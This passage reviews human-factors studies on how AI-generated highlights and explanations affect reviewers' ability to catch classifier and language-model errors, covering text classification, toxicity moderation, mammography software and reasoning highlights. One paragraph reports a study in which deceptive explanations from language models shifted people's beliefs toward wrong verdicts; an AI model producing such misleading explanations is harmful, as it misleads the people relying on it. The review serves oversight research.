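Scores were 0.02 to 0.04 lower with neutral highlights than with no highlights, and 0.17 to 0.54 lower with bad ones. A reader can stop at a highlight that looks like an answer, but has a reason to read past one that has nothing to do with the question. However, the rows cover different documents, and abstracts that attract misleading highlights may be harder to classify even without them. Ramírez and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

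Oddly, workers who saw only poor highlights decided faster than workers in the 33% group. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people learned to ignore highlights that were always useless and looked elsewhere, whereas people who saw a mixture had to keep working out whether each one was useful. In practice, automatic highlights are nearly always a mixture. The suggested explanation may be right, but on the social technology question the fastest group was also less accurate than the group with useful highlights, so some of those workers may have answered from the wrong passage.

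### What the saved time costs

A follow-up with 255 workers used only long abstracts and the social technology question. It compared no highlights with highlights that were useful on 83% of documents. With highlights, the median time per abstract fell from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds (44%) when each page held six abstracts, and from 31.45 to 20.65 seconds (34%) in a longer task with three per page. Median accuracy was 67% in every group.

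The comparison on the six-abstract pages is not quite fair, because 41% of the workers assigned to that task took it on when it had highlights and only 23% did when it didn't. Those who took it on without highlights were probably more committed, which could have hidden some benefit of highlights to accuracy. The higher uptake also shows that people find highlighted text less daunting, which an employer might value for its own sake.

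The time savings probably came from reading less. On the social technology question, workers in the main experiment spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones when given highlights, and Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the marked text as documents get longer. This is efficient if the marked text is sufficient, but otherwise a reader may miss an error even in sentences she looks at. *Reading and skimming clinical information* (2025) tracked the eye movements of medical students. Students reading for comprehension spent longer rereading inaccurate statements than accurate ones, a sign that they had noticed something wrong. When they were skimming, the difference was not significant. The study did not use highlights, so its findings apply to them only if marked passages make people skim the rest.

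Ramírez and colleagues also tested highlights from software, with 1,035 workers and 8,129 judgements. Two programs, BertSum and Refresh, picked the most important sentence of a document without regard to the question. A third, Bert-QA, used the 2018 language model BERT to search for a passage that answered the question. The researchers judged 18% to 62% of these highlights useful, depending on the program and the question. None of the programs improved workers' accuracy, and F1 was lower with each program's highlights than without highlights on every question. On the social technology question, for example, F1 was 0.677 to 0.684 with the programs' highlights and 0.733 without.

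Bert-QA looked for supporting text even when there was none. If a paper had nothing to do with social technology, the program still highlighted the closest passage it could find, which a reviewer could easily mistake for evidence that the answer was yes. Ramírez and colleagues would have preferred it to highlight a passage showing that the paper was about something else, or to highlight nothing. Current language models are far more capable than Bert-QA, but any system that must always produce a quotation has the same problem when the correct answer depends on something being absent.

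Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) released the data in *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*, so anyone can examine how particular highlights affected judgements of particular documents. The dataset contains 27,711 individual judgements from 1,851 workers, along with the highlights and their grades. It covers only abstracts and product reviews. Workers never had a model's answer to accept or reject, so the data can't be used to measure how often people catch errors or wrongly reject correct answers.

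### Can readers ignore bad highlighting?

Students who buy used textbooks have the same problem as Ramírez's workers, since a previous owner may have highlighted the wrong things. In 1997, Silvers and Kreiner compared students who read passages with inappropriate highlighting with students who read clean copies. According to a summary by Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, the students with inappropriate highlighting scored lower on comprehension, and warning students to ignore it did not raise their scores. In 2009, Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez again found that it harmed comprehension. It also made students worse at judging how well they had understood the text, so readers may not know that they have missed something.

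The effect may differ between readers. In *Do highlights affect comprehension*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak grouped readers by cognitive style, in this case how strongly a detail's surroundings affect their perception of it. Irrelevant highlights significantly lowered comprehension in one group.

Doing something active with the text may protect readers from bad highlighting. In *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects*, Gier, Kreiner and colleagues (2011) tested whether students could counteract bad highlighting by adding their own with an electronic highlighter. In related experiments, 30 students traced the text with a finger as if highlighting it, and another 30 used blue highlighters. The usual harm did not appear in either group, but with so few students, the experiments could have missed a small effect.

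These experiments are good evidence that bad highlights can interfere with reading even when the reader knows they are bad and has no machine to defer to. They are weaker evidence about decisions, because a comprehension test can ask about any part of a passage, so the student can lose points for almost anything she skips. The hotel employee needs to read only enough of the review to judge one label, and she can skip the sentence about posting from a phone without judging it any worse.

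A laboratory experiment on visual search had more encouraging results about distrust. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. For one group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of those displays and an L in the other 25%. For a second group the proportions were reversed, and a third group saw no circles. Nobody was told how accurate the circles were, but everyone had 50 practice displays with feedback.

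| | No circles | Circles usually wrong | Circles usually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, all displays with a T | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Found the T when it was circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T when an L was circled | – | 62% | 42% |

Wrong highlights can do more harm when people have good reason to rely on them. People whose circles were usually right found more targets overall, but when a circle was in the wrong place, they missed 58% of targets, compared with 37% for people who saw no circles. People who saw mostly wrong circles did about as well on the misleading displays as people who saw none, apparently because they had learned to keep searching.

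This partly conflicts with the finding that students couldn't benefit from a warning. Moher's participants may have done better because they had practice and feedback, which teach people more than an instruction does. But Moher had earlier found that a conspicuous object could make people stop searching early and miss targets, even when it was never the target. So distrust protects people only sometimes, and it isn't clear why. Applying results from letter searches to text is also complicated, because a reader has to understand a sentence before she can tell whether it was worth marking.

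### Toxic comments and empty highlights

When a model marks only evidence for one answer, readers can also draw conclusions from the absence of marks. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) observed this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They had 108 crowd workers rate comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 54 people rating each comment. They sorted the comments into four levels by the share of raters who called them toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. Then 480 other people each read 48 comments and guessed the level of each, earning a small bonus for every correct guess.

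The model used recurrent neural networks, which process text word by word. Like some of the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, it classified a text using only the words it had selected. Training pushed it to select everything toxic, so that whatever remained would look harmless. It therefore tended to select nothing in comments it classified as harmless.

Carton and colleagues deliberately chose comments that the model often got wrong. It picked the right level for 86% of ordinary comments from this source, but for only 37.5% of those in the experiment. People were more accurate than that without help, so they could not improve just by agreeing with the model more. The instructions warned them that the model was "not entirely reliable".

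Each of the six groups had 80 people. Besides the full highlights, Carton and colleagues tried "partial" highlights, which kept only the passage that best supported the prediction, and "keyword" highlights. The keywords came from a separate, much simpler classifier that treats certain words as toxic regardless of context.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
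|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction, no highlights | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

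"Too low" and "too high" are guesses that underestimated or overestimated a comment's toxicity. Carton and colleagues call their frequencies false negative and false positive rates, but these are shares of all judgements, since the two rates and accuracy add up to one.

Seeing the model's prediction made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and added 1.7 seconds per comment. Adding highlights removed that delay, cutting the time by 16%, from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds, but barely changed accuracy or overall agreement. The drop in agreement that Qu and colleagues attributed to this experiment appeared only for comments the model called toxic, while highlights tended to increase agreement for comments it called non-toxic.

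Highlights without predictions changed the kind of mistake people made. Underestimates rose from 27.6% of judgements to 35.3%, and overestimates fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy was not. For a person judging 48 comments, that is nearly four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates.

Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic text the model had failed to mark. The marks may also have emphasized how little of a comment was objectionable, since a single red word in a long comment can look minor.

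An empty highlight could have the same effect. The instructions described the highlighting as the algorithm's attempt to mark toxic content, so if a comment had no red, the algorithm had apparently found nothing toxic. People in the "no prediction" group could thus infer a low prediction without seeing one. That inference was often wrong in this sample, because the model underestimated the toxicity of 39.6% of the comments. About half the comments had a non-toxic prediction and little or no highlighting, so this effect may account for much of the shift. An unmarked comment gave people nothing specific to dispute, whereas they could decide that a red word was harmless in context.

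The experiment can't separate inattention from this kind of inference, because both lead to underestimates. Separating them would require a group that saw the same highlights but was told that the software marked only a sample of the toxic words. For that group, an unmarked comment would be weak evidence of the model's prediction.

The three types of highlight did not differ significantly on any measure. Among the groups that saw predictions, the partial version had the most underestimates and the fewest overestimates, as one would expect if less red makes a comment seem milder, but the differences could be chance. Carton and colleagues also hadn't selected comments to bring out differences between the versions. Keywords did about as well as the full version, even though they came from a different classifier and had no necessary connection to the prediction on the screen. Marking suspicious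 words was therefore enough to save time, without showing reviewers how the model reached its answer.

With this shift, a moderator would leave up more comments that most people would find toxic. Carton and colleagues warn that highlights could worsen an existing tendency to miss such comments. They suggest that showing no highlights may be better when time isn't short, because people then have to work through their disagreements with the classifier. The size of the shift could be quite different in a real moderation queue, because their participants were untrained and saw comments out of context, and the sample was far more toxic and the model far less accurate than in normal use.

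### Missing marks on mammograms

Doctors faced the problem of empty highlights earlier, in breast cancer screening. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a tumour, and a trained reader then decides whether to call the patient back. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines how wrong or missing marks affect readers' decisions.

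The researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers judged the cases with the marks. The researchers were surprised at how many cancers these readers missed, so they had 19 different readers judge the same cases without marks, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

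| Cases | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some areas marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Readers with marks caught less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without them. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and from their comments Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those excluded, readers with marks caught 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without marks caught 54%, still a large and significant difference.

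Readers with marks were also more often right about healthy patients, which suggests that they had become less willing to call anyone back. For the unmarked cases, signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.75 for readers with marks and 1.07 for readers without, where a hit is calling back a patient with cancer. The criterion, which is higher when readers are less willing to call patients back, was about 1.18 with marks and 0.64 without. These are rough figures from group averages, but the criterion changed more than the sensitivity. The readers seem to have treated the absence of marks as reassurance.

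That was reasonable, given what they had seen before. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the software, in which each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in a set were cancers. In the new set, a third were, and nobody had told the readers that the software would miss so many more cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

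Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations like the ones for toxic comments. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly and never seen the tumour. Or they may have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The software's makers intended it only to help readers find abnormalities, so it was a mistake to use it to judge them, but nothing in its design prevented this.

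Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with marks also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, though not significantly, and missing marks can't explain that. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the groups. A lack of qualifications is an unlikely reason for the poorer results of the group with marks, because 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 readers without marks.

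In the earlier trial, where the software missed far fewer cancers, marks had no significant average effect on how many cancers or healthy patients readers judged correctly. But a later analysis of the trial by Alberdi's group, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, found that marks helped or did harm depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

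The mammogram results apply best to tasks where the reviewer is looking for something that may not be there, such as abuse in a comment or a side effect in a patient's notes. In those tasks, too, a page with no highlights looks like a sign that there is nothing to find. The results apply less well to the hotel employee, who can see both praise and complaints and has to weigh them. Because the participants were practising screeners, the results also suggest that training and high stakes are not enough to remove the effect.

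The order in which people see the material and the marks may matter more. Readers in Alberdi's study had instructions to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) made that order compulsory for some participants by showing the marks only after they had searched each image. They missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them. The equivalent for text would be to show the yellow highlights only after a reviewer has read the whole hotel review, which would lose most of the time that highlights save.

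## When a misleading highlight makes a wrong answer convincing

Even if a reviewer reads the whole text first, a highlight can mislead her by giving her evidence for a wrong answer. Suppose the hotel employee has read the whole review and is fairly sure the guest was happy. Then she sees the label "negative" and a highlight on the sentence about the forty-minute wait for breakfast. The highlighted sentence gives her a reason to change her mind, which the label alone would not, and it is true that the guest waited forty minutes.

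### A passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question

For example, one question in an experiment from *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the accompanying passage, he received the title Khagan only after his death, when his son Ögedei took it for himself and extended it to his father. The same sentence includes a bracketed note that Genghis was also to be "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included the words "posthumously declared".

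A reviewer who compares the answer with the highlighted words finds reasons to accept it. The words are about the right man, they include "posthumously", which also appears in the question, and "declared" sounds like someone conferring a title. She also has less reason to keep looking, because she went to the passage to find out what happened after his death and has found a line about it. The highlight leaves her more confident than the answer alone would have, even though she hasn't checked whether "founder" is a title.

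To catch the mistake, she has to compare "founder" with "Khagan", and the highlights draw her attention to only one of them. Highlights on the tribes that Genghis Khan subdued would probably have done less harm. They would have given her no reason to accept the answer, so she would have had to read more of the text, and the correct title is earlier in the same sentence. This fits the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, where scores were much lower with highlights that pointed to the wrong answer than with highlights that gave no information.

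### More helpful highlights, more accepted errors

Pafla and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations made by people work better than those made by machines. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and justify their answers. This produced 74 highlights and 82 written explanations, most of which copied or paraphrased the passage. The machine answers came from a version of BERT with about 335 million parameters. Two methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, scored how much each word had contributed to BERT's answer. The researchers marked the 15 highest-scoring words because people had marked about 15 on average.

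Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong, without being told the proportion. Each person saw only one type of explanation, or none, and everyone believed that the answers and explanations came from an AI. The explanation always supported the answer. For wrong answers, the human highlights came from people who had made the mistake themselves and had marked the text that seemed to them to justify it.

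| AI answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (544 judgements) | 515 (94.7%) | 29 (5.3%) |
| Wrong (544 judgements) | 261 (48.0%) | 283 (52.0%) |

Across all groups, people almost never rejected a right answer but accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Their confidence was only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they had judged an answer correctly.

Five of the groups judged the same set of questions with different highlights or none:

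| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients highlights | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| No highlights | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Conservative LRP highlights | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (72%) |

People rated human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also decided faster with human highlights than with integrated gradients. Yet the group shown integrated gradients made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues suggest that these highlights were unhelpful enough to make people examine the answers more closely. Since 90% of all misjudgements in the study were acceptances of wrong answers, a group with more misjudgements probably accepted more wrong answers.

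When an answer is right, a highlight that marks what people expect confirms it and saves them time. When the answer is wrong, such a highlight makes the error easier to accept. This has been called the dilemma of AI errors. A poor highlight at least alerts people that something may be wrong.

The dilemma follows from the idea of diagnostic value. If highlights look wrong beside 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the difference is 50 percentage points. A designer who makes every highlight more plausible might lower those rates to 10% and 0%. Users would probably like the new highlights better, but the difference would be only 10 points. An improvement would help reviewers catch errors only if it made highlights more plausible beside right answers but not beside wrong ones.

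The experiment is weaker evidence for the dilemma than the table suggests. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and each group had only 15 or 16 people. The groups also didn't all see the same wrong answers, because the human highlights came with human answers. The groups with written explanations did not differ significantly either. People who saw ChatGPT's explanations judged 68% of answers correctly, compared with 73% for people who judged the same questions with no explanation.

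Pafla and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). They take this as a sign that trust leads to overreliance. But people rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so their judgements may have affected their trust instead. Someone who spotted all four wrong answers had good reason to distrust the AI, while someone who missed them all would think it was always right. Distrust was also more useful in this study than it would be with a more accurate AI, because half the answers were wrong.

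An observation from before the study suggests why highlights can reassure people who are already mistaken. When the researchers looked over the machine highlights, they noticed that they approved of the ones that marked the words they would have marked. They call this explanation confirmation bias. A reviewer who misread the Genghis Khan passage the same way the model did would likewise approve of its highlight and take it as independent support for her mistake.

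### Highlights in a model's reasoning

BERT copied its answers from the passage, but newer language models write out their reasoning, so a reviewer has more to check. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, which links that reasoning to the facts it uses. The highlights point to facts in the question, not to outside sources or inconsistencies in the answer.

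The method uses a prompt with eight worked examples. Following these, the model first copies the question, putting numbered tags around the facts it treats as important. It then writes its reasoning and puts the matching tag around each mention of those facts. Ordinary software turns the tags into colours, so a number in the reasoning has the same colour as its source in the question. In the examples they tagged by hand, the researchers marked a phrase as a key fact if the question couldn't be answered without it. They used the method with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. On most kinds of task, it made the models' own answers about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on average.

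For the test with people, the researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong responses to arithmetic word problems, and 30 of each to reading questions that involve counting or adding. They then made a copy of each of these 120 responses without the tags, for a total of 240 versions. Both versions of a response had the same wording, so any difference in how people judged them should come from the colours.

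The "240 cases" in the paper are these versions, which were judged by 63 students. Each student judged 10 responses, either all with highlights or all without, so the comparison is between two groups of roughly 30 students. They made at most 630 judgements, or about 2.6 per version.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
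| Wrong answers rejected (error detection) | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students who saw highlights took 24% less time and accepted more of the right answers, but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. Signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.14 with highlights and 1.39 without. The criterion, where a higher value means readier to accept an answer, is about 0.45 with highlights and 0.11 without. These rough figures suggest that highlights mainly made students readier to accept answers, and perhaps also somewhat worse at telling right from wrong.

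Students' results varied a great deal. If the spread Nguyen and colleagues report is between students, and the two groups were equal in size, the 17-point drop in error detection has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the same assumptions, the 6-point gain on right answers has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

The time limit may have exaggerated both differences. Students had two minutes for each response, and the researchers counted running out of time as a verdict of "incorrect", so a student who timed out on a wrong answer got credit for catching it. Students without highlights were slower and probably timed out more often, which would raise both their error detection and the share of right answers they appeared to reject. But time-outs probably don't explain the whole drop in error detection. If no one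 with highlights timed out, students without highlights would have had to time out on about 38% of the wrong answers to produce a gap this large. They timed out on at most 21% of the right answers, since that was their total rejection rate for right answers, time-outs included.

Some of the errors that students accepted show how accurate highlights can mislead. In one, a football report says that Garrett Hartley kicked a 46-yard and a 19-yard field goal in the fourth quarter, and later that he ended the game with one from 37 yards. The question was how many field goals he kicked in that quarter. The model answered two and did not highlight the 37-yard kick. Everything it highlighted was true and relevant. A reviewer who traced each colour back to the question would have confirmed both kicks and might well have stopped without looking for a third.

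In another example, a man has 90 towards a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model correctly calculated the club's share as 84 but did not subtract it, so it gave 330 as the amount he still needed. The right answer is 246. The highlights marked the facts correctly here too. Highlights of this kind show where the numbers came from, but a reviewer can check every one of them without checking the calculation.

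Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still help overall, because language models are usually right. They estimate a reviewer's accuracy as

M × A + (1 − M) × D

where M is the share of the model's answers that are right, A is the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and D is her error detection. With the rates from the experiment, highlights come out ahead once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. On average, the estimate improved by about 3 percentage points across the tasks they considered. It fell on one set of questions about spatial relations, where the models made many more mistakes.

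Highlights raise students' overall accuracy but make them worse at catching errors. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right, students with highlights would judge about 815 correctly, and students without them about 782. But the students with highlights would miss 45 of the 100 wrong answers, compared with 28 for the others. Their overall accuracy is higher only because they would wrongly reject about 140 right answers instead of 191. A reviewer whose job is to catch errors would therefore do that job worse with highlights.

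### Wrong answers that are hard to dispute

In these experiments, a careful reader could check the answer against the text, but some labels are more debatable. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) showed 163 people photographs labelled by an image network, each next to a similar photograph from the network's training data. For half of the mislabelled photographs, boxes also marked the part that had influenced the label and the matching part of the training photograph. People then rated their agreement that the label was correct from 1 to 5.

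The network labelled one photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons "Lemon", and the box marked the pulp of a lemon. This photograph was one of four in its set of 12 whose wrong labels people found fairly acceptable anyway. The average rating for these four was 3.04 with the box and 2.83 without it.

The difference is about a fifth of a point, and it comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the results. They chose the ambiguous photographs based on how people had rated them, and found the effect in one of the two sets. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

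The box may not have misled anyone about the pie. The picture does contain a lemon, and Kenny and colleagues argue that people reasonably judged the label less wrong once they saw what it was based on. But this effect is unwelcome for someone who has to decide whether to accept the label, such as a shop sorting product photographs, because the pie is still in the wrong category.

People have even less to help them catch an error when they can't judge the answer at all. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this situation in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. They gave 162 people data about patients, weather or water samples and asked them to predict whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether the water was safe to drink. The researchers avoided cases where an extreme value gave the answer away. Each person made a prediction,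 saw the prediction of a system called SAL3, and could then keep or change their own. SAL3 was a random classifier, and half of its predictions were wrong.

Some participants also saw an explanation. An algorithm looked for past cases that resembled the current one and calculated what percentage had the outcome SAL3 had predicted. If it was at least 60%, the explanation gave the percentage and listed the features the cases shared, such as the patient's age and smoking status. A lower percentage would not have been very persuasive, so the explanation instead listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction if their values had been different. The data in these explanations were real, but SAL3 had not used any of them.

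When people's first prediction differed from SAL3's, the odds that they switched were about 2.2 times as high with an explanation as without one (confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). With an explanation, they were also more confident in their final predictions and said they trusted the system more. People with no confidence in their first prediction switched about 87% of the time with an explanation and 71% without, while confident people rarely switched either way. However, the explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on unconfident people than on confident people.

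Sadeghi and colleagues counted switches to right and wrong predictions together, so their result shows that people complied more but doesn't directly measure error detection. Still, a random prediction is never a good reason to switch, and the explanations made it look like one. The researchers argue that explanations have the most influence where people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but they tested only hard tasks, so they can't show that the effect would be smaller on easy ones.

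A list of a patient's features is fairly close to a highlight, because it presents part of the data as the basis for the answer. A written explanation can also contain made-up claims. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate how true 20 statements were before and after seeing AI feedback. Explanations written to support the wrong verdict changed beliefs more than the wrong verdict alone, and more than honest explanations. People found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict.

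A highlight can't add a made-up fact, as these explanations did. It also doesn't explain how the marked text is supposed to support the answer, so the reader has to make that connection herself. In the Genghis Khan example, a written explanation would have had to claim that "founder of the Yuan dynasty" is a title, and a reader might have objected to that.

### Showing the case for the second-best answer

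If the problem is that highlights show only one side, an obvious remedy is to mark the other side too. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the study of book and beer reviews that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. A RoBERTa classifier labelled each review as positive or negative and showed its confidence, and LIME supplied the highlights. People judged 50 reviews each, and the classifier was right on 84% of them, close to people's accuracy on their own.

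A third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The researchers could not find software that gave reasonable explanations for these questions, so one of them condensed the book's explanations for the right answers and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option. When the model chose a wrong option, people saw a careful argument for it.

For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining only the model's preferred answer tended to help people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people did about 5 percentage points better with highlights than with confidence values alone when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the classifier's mistakes on books were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less. This learning was possible because participants found out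 after every review whether they had been right, which people checking AI output at work rarely do.

In an earlier pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried marking the evidence for each label in a different colour. This reduced the harm when the classifier was wrong, but people did slightly worse overall than with one-sided highlights. A reader who saw evidence for only one label could stop at a positive opening sentence and miss a negative ending. Marking both would show her the ending, but it would also show her evidence against the classifier's label in the many cases where that label was right.

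So they designed "adaptive" explanations, which show evidence for the second label only when the model is unsure. They set the cut-off at the classifier's median confidence for each set of reviews, about 89%. People saw evidence for only the predicted label in the 25 reviews above the cut-off, and for both labels in the 25 below it. The cut-off worked well for finding errors, because 7 of the classifier's 8 mistakes were in the less confident half.

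Adaptive explanations lowered agreement with the low-confidence predictions, compared with highlights for the predicted label alone. But they did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the prediction and its confidence. Bansal and colleagues also tried adaptive highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand, in case LIME's highlights were too poor. More people found these useful, but accuracy was no higher.

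Lower agreement with the classifier wasn't enough to make people more accurate. Of the 25 reviews with evidence for both labels, the classifier was wrong on 7 and right on 18. If the second highlight had made people 10 percentage points less likely to agree with each of those predictions, they would have corrected 0.7 more errors on average but changed 1.8 more right answers to wrong ones. To improve their overall accuracy, their agreement with the wrong predictions had to fall more than 2.6 times as far as their agreement with the right ones. A highlight for the other label could make them doubt the classifier, but they still had to work out which label was right.

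Adaptive explanations also don't protect people from the classifier's confident mistakes. Its eighth error was in the more confident half, where people saw a high confidence value and highlights only for the wrong label.

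## When wrong highlights confuse reviewers or lower their trust

A reviewer who isn't convinced by a wrong highlight may react in different ways. Suppose the hotel employee sees the label "negative" and a highlight on "Posted from my phone". She may doubt this one label and reread the review, or she may distrust all the classifier's labels. Or the highlight may confuse her, because she can't tell whether yellow marks the reason for the label or just something the software detected.

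Doubting individual labels helps if most of the labels reviewers doubt are incorrect. In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 20 of 200 reviews. Without highlights, an employee checking the labels rejects 8 of the 20 incorrect ones and 18 of the 180 correct ones.

| | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Right labels rejected (of 180) | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 8 | 18 | 170 |
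| Highlights make her doubt mostly wrong labels | 14 | 22 | 172 |
| Highlights make her distrust the whole classifier | 14 | 55 | 139 |

She catches six more errors in both cases with highlights than she did without them. But when she distrusts the whole classifier, she also rejects 55 right labels, 37 more than without highlights. The 55 assumes that she is no better than before at telling right labels from wrong ones (her sensitivity stays at about 1.03). General distrust would help more if it made her read every review carefully, but then the classifier would save her no time.

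Confusing a reviewer helps even less. If she doesn't know that yellow highlights mark the classifier's evidence, an irrelevant highlight gives her no reason to doubt the label beside it more than any other, even if irrelevant highlights appear mostly beside wrong labels.

People can doubt a single output without an explanation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants from their CVs and a system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People trusted the low scores less and departed further from them, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was largely because those scores clashed with their expectations. Half the participants also saw explanations, which made little difference to how closely they followed the accurate scores but kept them closer to the inaccurate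 ones. The useful doubt seems to have come from comparing the score with the CV, and the explanations reduced its effect on people's ratings.

### Medical articles with the wrong topic

Participants described all three reactions to highlights in interviews after a study of medical articles. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, used the same kind of classifiers and sentence highlights as in their film-genre study. They recruited 30 people who had or were working towards a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field. Eight had a background in biomedical science and 18 in information and library science.

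Each participant read the titles and abstracts of 24 articles. The subject given for each article, such as COVID-19, was correct. A classifier had then assigned a narrower topic, such as mortality, and the participant had to say whether that topic was right. Half the topics were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. They judged 12 articles with no aid and 12 with a confidence value and sentence highlights. Half the participants started with the aids and half without them, and every article appeared once with the aids and once without.

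| | No aid | Confidence values and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Agreement rate | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| Error detection | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Wrongful rejection | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| Time per article | 105 s | 120 s |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| How understandable the predictions seemed (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |

As with the film genres, the error detection rates are calculated from the other figures. The aids did not significantly change accuracy or the agreement rate. They did significantly increase the time people took, their confidence, and how understandable the predictions seemed. People felt much surer of themselves with the aids but still got 37% of their decisions wrong.

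In the interviews, 25 of the 30 participants described using highlights to question the system. One said that when the most influential sentences "do not make sense to me", "I confirm the system is wrong". Sometimes a highlighted sentence contained words related to the topic but was only about future research, so the reader could see that the article itself was about something else. In such cases, readers doubted a particular output because of evidence they could check.

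Ten people lost trust after the aids made mistakes. One said, "I was confused and stopped using the system" after finding that it "made obvious mistakes". At least five people must have been in both groups, since 25 and 10 add up to more than 30. So the same highlights could help someone question individual predictions and also lower their trust in the system.

The agreement rate barely changed, which suggests that losing trust did not make people reject more topics. Some of the people who lost trust may have gone back to reading the abstracts without the aids. Others may have become more willing to agree. Several accepted wrong topics after seeing a high confidence value and relevant words in the highlighted sentences, without checking how the article used those words. Another 23 people said they had used highlights to double-check decisions they had already made, which could explain why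 confidence rose so much more than accuracy.

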